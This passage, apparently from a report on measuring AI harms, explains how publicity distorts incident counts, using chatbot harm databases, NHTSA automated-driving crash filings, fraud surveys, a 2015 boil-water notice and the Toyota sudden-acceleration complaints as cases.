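| 1.5 | 79% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 39% |

The computer also draws harm and exposure independently, although both are calculated from the same number of conversations. If that number is too high, both estimates are too high and the error cancels out of the ratio, so independent draws add uncertainty that the ratio doesn't have. Errors in OpenAI's test scores are the more serious worry, and they do not cancel.

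### Why 9.6 divided by 1.7 is not reporting inflation

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the incident databases for cases that matched their question. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, a factor of 9.6, while harmful conversations grew by a factor of only 1.7. The ratio of these factors is almost six, but the reporting probability did not necessarily grow by that much.

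This would be a mistake because the two figures measure different things. Most of the OECD entries concern people who physically harmed themselves, the lawsuits that followed, or chatbots' general tendency to respond badly. The 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot gave a poor answer, and most of these presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report. Injuries may have grown faster or more slowly than poor answers. To calculate a reporting probability, the analyst has to count the same kind of event in the database and in the world.

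Without duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If nothing had changed, there would still be a 31% chance of at least three of the four cases falling in 2025. Dividing this threefold increase by 1.7 would still mean comparing injuries with conversations.

The AI Incident Database had two matches in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Only six of the twelve were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, and three were general stories, including one added because OpenAI published a figure for how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

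The effect is far larger if an analyst counts people affected instead of incidents. The language model that assessed the entries estimated 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two of the general stories account for nearly all the increase. A company that publishes more about its problems can therefore look more dangerous than one that publishes nothing.

A valid calculation would need a count of chatbot-related deaths and injuries that does not depend on news coverage. Coroners could supply one if they routinely recorded whether the person had discussed suicide with a chatbot, but no such count appears to exist.

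### Crashes that companies must report

The data on driverless cars are closer to suitable. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies must report these crashes whether or not journalists are interested, so publicity should affect these reports much less than it affects database entries.

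Mengesha and colleagues compared the reports with the distance driven.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 |
| Miles driven (estimate) | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 |

The crash count may include the same crash reported by two companies, but it is still more reliable than the mileage, because nobody publishes total miles for each calendar year. Mengesha and colleagues combined figures from an industry association with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average.

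Using 68% instead would reduce the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raise the crash rate to 7.5 per million miles. Using 49% would give about 234 million miles and a rate of 4.4. The rate still falls in either case. But the companies have an interest in high mileage figures, because more miles lower the rate for the same number of crashes.

These filings cannot show who was at fault, since they include crashes that another driver caused. They also don't show whether a human driver would have crashed more often on the same roads. If the agency changed the minimum damage that companies must report, the counts before and after the change would not be comparable.

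A legal duty to report does not guarantee complete reporting, either. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They point out that the prospect of fines can deter people from voluntarily reporting to a regulator. This is one reason systems for learning from mistakes are usually separate from those for punishing them.

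Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Better reporting could therefore raise the count by at most 10%.

### Surveys and court records

Surveys measure use well. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. These figures do not depend on companies, but they cannot show a change within 90 days unless someone repeats the survey often.

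Surveys are much less useful for rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 users will most likely find no victims. Publicity can also influence the answers, because people who have just read about a scandal may be quicker to blame a chatbot for something that happened to them.

For common harms such as fraud, researchers can measure the reporting probability directly by asking victims in a survey whether they told anyone. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which about 4.8% of US consumer fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. They use this share to estimate the number of victims of deepfake investment scams, multiplying complaints by about 20.

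The interviews for that research took place between 2005 and 2017, so the share of victims who complain may have changed. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If the share of victims who complain had risen from 4.8% to 7.3% between those years, that would explain the whole increase. Only the same survey, run in both years, could rule that out.

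Court records are most useful for individual cases. They can contain dates, saved conversations and sworn statements that never appeared in a newspaper. But a lawsuit presents one side's allegations, and many cases end in a settlement before a court decides what caused the harm. Publicity also affects these records, since a family may learn only from the news that it could sue.

Documented cases are usually too few to show a trend. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful US arrests involving facial recognition in each year from 2022 to 2024. Police use of facial recognition was growing during this time, but the steady count does not mean the technology became safer, because most wrongful arrests may never reach a court or a newspaper.

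### A boil-water notice and a laboratory test

Laboratory tests can sometimes show whether a health harm really increased. In August 2015 a water company in north-west England found small amounts of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, in the supply. About 300,000 households received a notice to boil their tap water. *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) compared the month of the notice with the month before.

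In the two areas under the notice, Blackpool and Lancashire, visits to family doctors for gastroenteritis rose by 24.8% and visits for diarrhoea by 28.5%. Visits did not rise significantly in two neighbouring areas. Local investigators could not link any laboratory-confirmed infection to the water supply, even though this pattern resembled an outbreak. Elliot and colleagues conclude that people were probably no more ill than usual but were more likely to seek help, as the notice had advised.

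Vomiting is an imperfect control because the parasite can cause it too, though it might seem reasonable because people with a stomach illness could report either symptom. The table shows the correction applied to the published averages.

| Area and service | Growth in diarrhoea | Growth in vomiting | Corrected change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackpool, family doctors | 1.35 | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| Lancashire, family doctors | 1.21 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
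| Blackpool, telephone advice | 1.72 | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| Lancashire, telephone advice | 1.61 | 0.94 | 1.71 |

If the water made nobody ill, the correct estimate is about 1. Using the control gives an estimate close to 1 for visits to doctors in Blackpool, but the estimate for telephone calls seeking advice suggests a large outbreak. Some of the variation is chance, and the growth in vomiting visits in Blackpool was statistically uncertain. Still, an analyst with only the telephone data would have reached the wrong conclusion.

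Doctors ordered more laboratory tests after the notice, an average of 264 a week at the peak compared with 155 before. More tests can find more infections even if no more people are ill, so the share of tests that are positive is a better guide to whether illness increased than the number of positive results. That share stayed low at the peak of testing.

Later in the month, detections in Blackpool did rise, from about one a week to seven and then twelve. Infections were rising across England at the time, and investigators did not have the information to trace individual cases to the water. The evidence against an outbreak is strong but not conclusive.

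Illness really did rise in Östersund, Sweden, in November 2010. Several employers told health officials that 10% to 20% of their staff had gastroenteritis. *Large Outbreak of Cryptosporidium hominis Infection Transmitted through the Public Water Supply* reports that the authorities told people to boil their water only after 14 of the first 20 patients tested were found to have the parasite Cryptosporidium. Publicity about the notice therefore could not have caused the earlier illness. Officials then used an online questionnaire to estimate the size of the outbreak, although people who had been ill were probably more likely to fill it in.

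### Sudden acceleration in Toyota cars

A technology can have a defect and still attract many complaints that the defect does not explain. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego, and four people died. Investigators found that a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles that October, and further recalls in January 2010 brought the total above seven million. Congress held seven hearings, and witnesses at some of them blamed a hidden fault in the electronics.

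NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) examined about 3,050 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, received between January 2000 and early March 2010. Of these, 71% arrived after the October recall and 43% in February and March 2010. The monthly rate in those last weeks was roughly 160 times the average before the recall.

Complaints about other manufacturers and other faults also increased, but far less. Total complaints to NHTSA rose from 38,000 in 2009 to 65,000 in 2010, a factor of 1.7. Using that total as a control would have removed very little of the Toyota increase.

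Complaints about old incidents gave better evidence of whether harm or only reporting had changed. Before October 2009, NHTSA had received 11 complaints in almost ten years about deaths possibly linked to sudden acceleration in Toyotas. It received 39 more in the next five months, and half of those concerned crashes more than two years old. The publicity cannot have caused those crashes, and the same reasoning applies to AI harms that come to light late.

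NHTSA's account also describes how a high complaint count can lead to more complaints. NHTSA opened a widely publicised investigation into Toyota's electronic throttle in 2004, and complaints jumped. Between 2005 and 2009, it received four petitions to investigate again, which cited the high number of complaints. News about each new inquiry brought in more complaints. AI incident counts could grow in the same way if journalists report a record number and readers respond by submitting more incidents.

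The Truth About Cars (2010), a trade website, tried to avoid the problem by counting only complaints made before Toyota's floor-mat warning of September 2009. Toyota had 4.81 complaints per 100,000 cars sold and Ford had 3.12. Toyota's rate was still the highest, but the gap was much smaller than in the full count. The earlier investigations had already drawn attention to Toyota, so even this comparison may overstate the difference.

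#### What the cars had recorded

NHTSA inspected vehicles from 58 crashes to find out what had happened. Many modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores the position of the pedals in the seconds before a crash. NHTSA could not use the recorder data in 6 cases and found that 12 others did not involve unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, it attributed one to a trapped pedal and 39 to drivers who had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 29 of those 39 cases, the recorder showed no braking.

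NASA engineers examined the electronics separately. They found that two simultaneous faults could in theory open the throttle, but found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

The inspections are strong evidence about individual crashes, but NHTSA did not choose the cars at random. It needed recent crashes and cars with readable recorders, so the result of 39 out of 40 may not apply to older models. Some critics also distrusted the prototype reader it used for Toyota's recorders, although NHTSA checked the readings in track tests. NHTSA had an interest in the result too, because it had closed earlier investigations of the throttle without finding a defect. NASA's involvement makes this less of a concern.

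Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, objected that officials had presented NASA's findings as clearing the electronics even though the engineers had found ways for the throttle to open. In October 2013 a jury found that faults in the throttle system could have caused unintended acceleration, according to doc.surf's *2009 2011 toyota vehicle recalls*. The verdict concerned only one case, so it does not show how common such faults were.

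Consumer Reports' *Special report* (2011) found that complaints fell in the year after their February 2010 peak. The repairs may have prevented some incidents, but we would also expect complaints to fall as news coverage faded. Complaint counts alone are not enough to separate these two effects.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of an event data recorder is the saved conversation. An investigator could read a sample of conversations from before and after a scandal and use the same rules to judge whether the chatbot had contributed to the harm. Unlike NHTSA's inspectors, the investigator would usually need cooperation from the user, a court or the company that made the chatbot.
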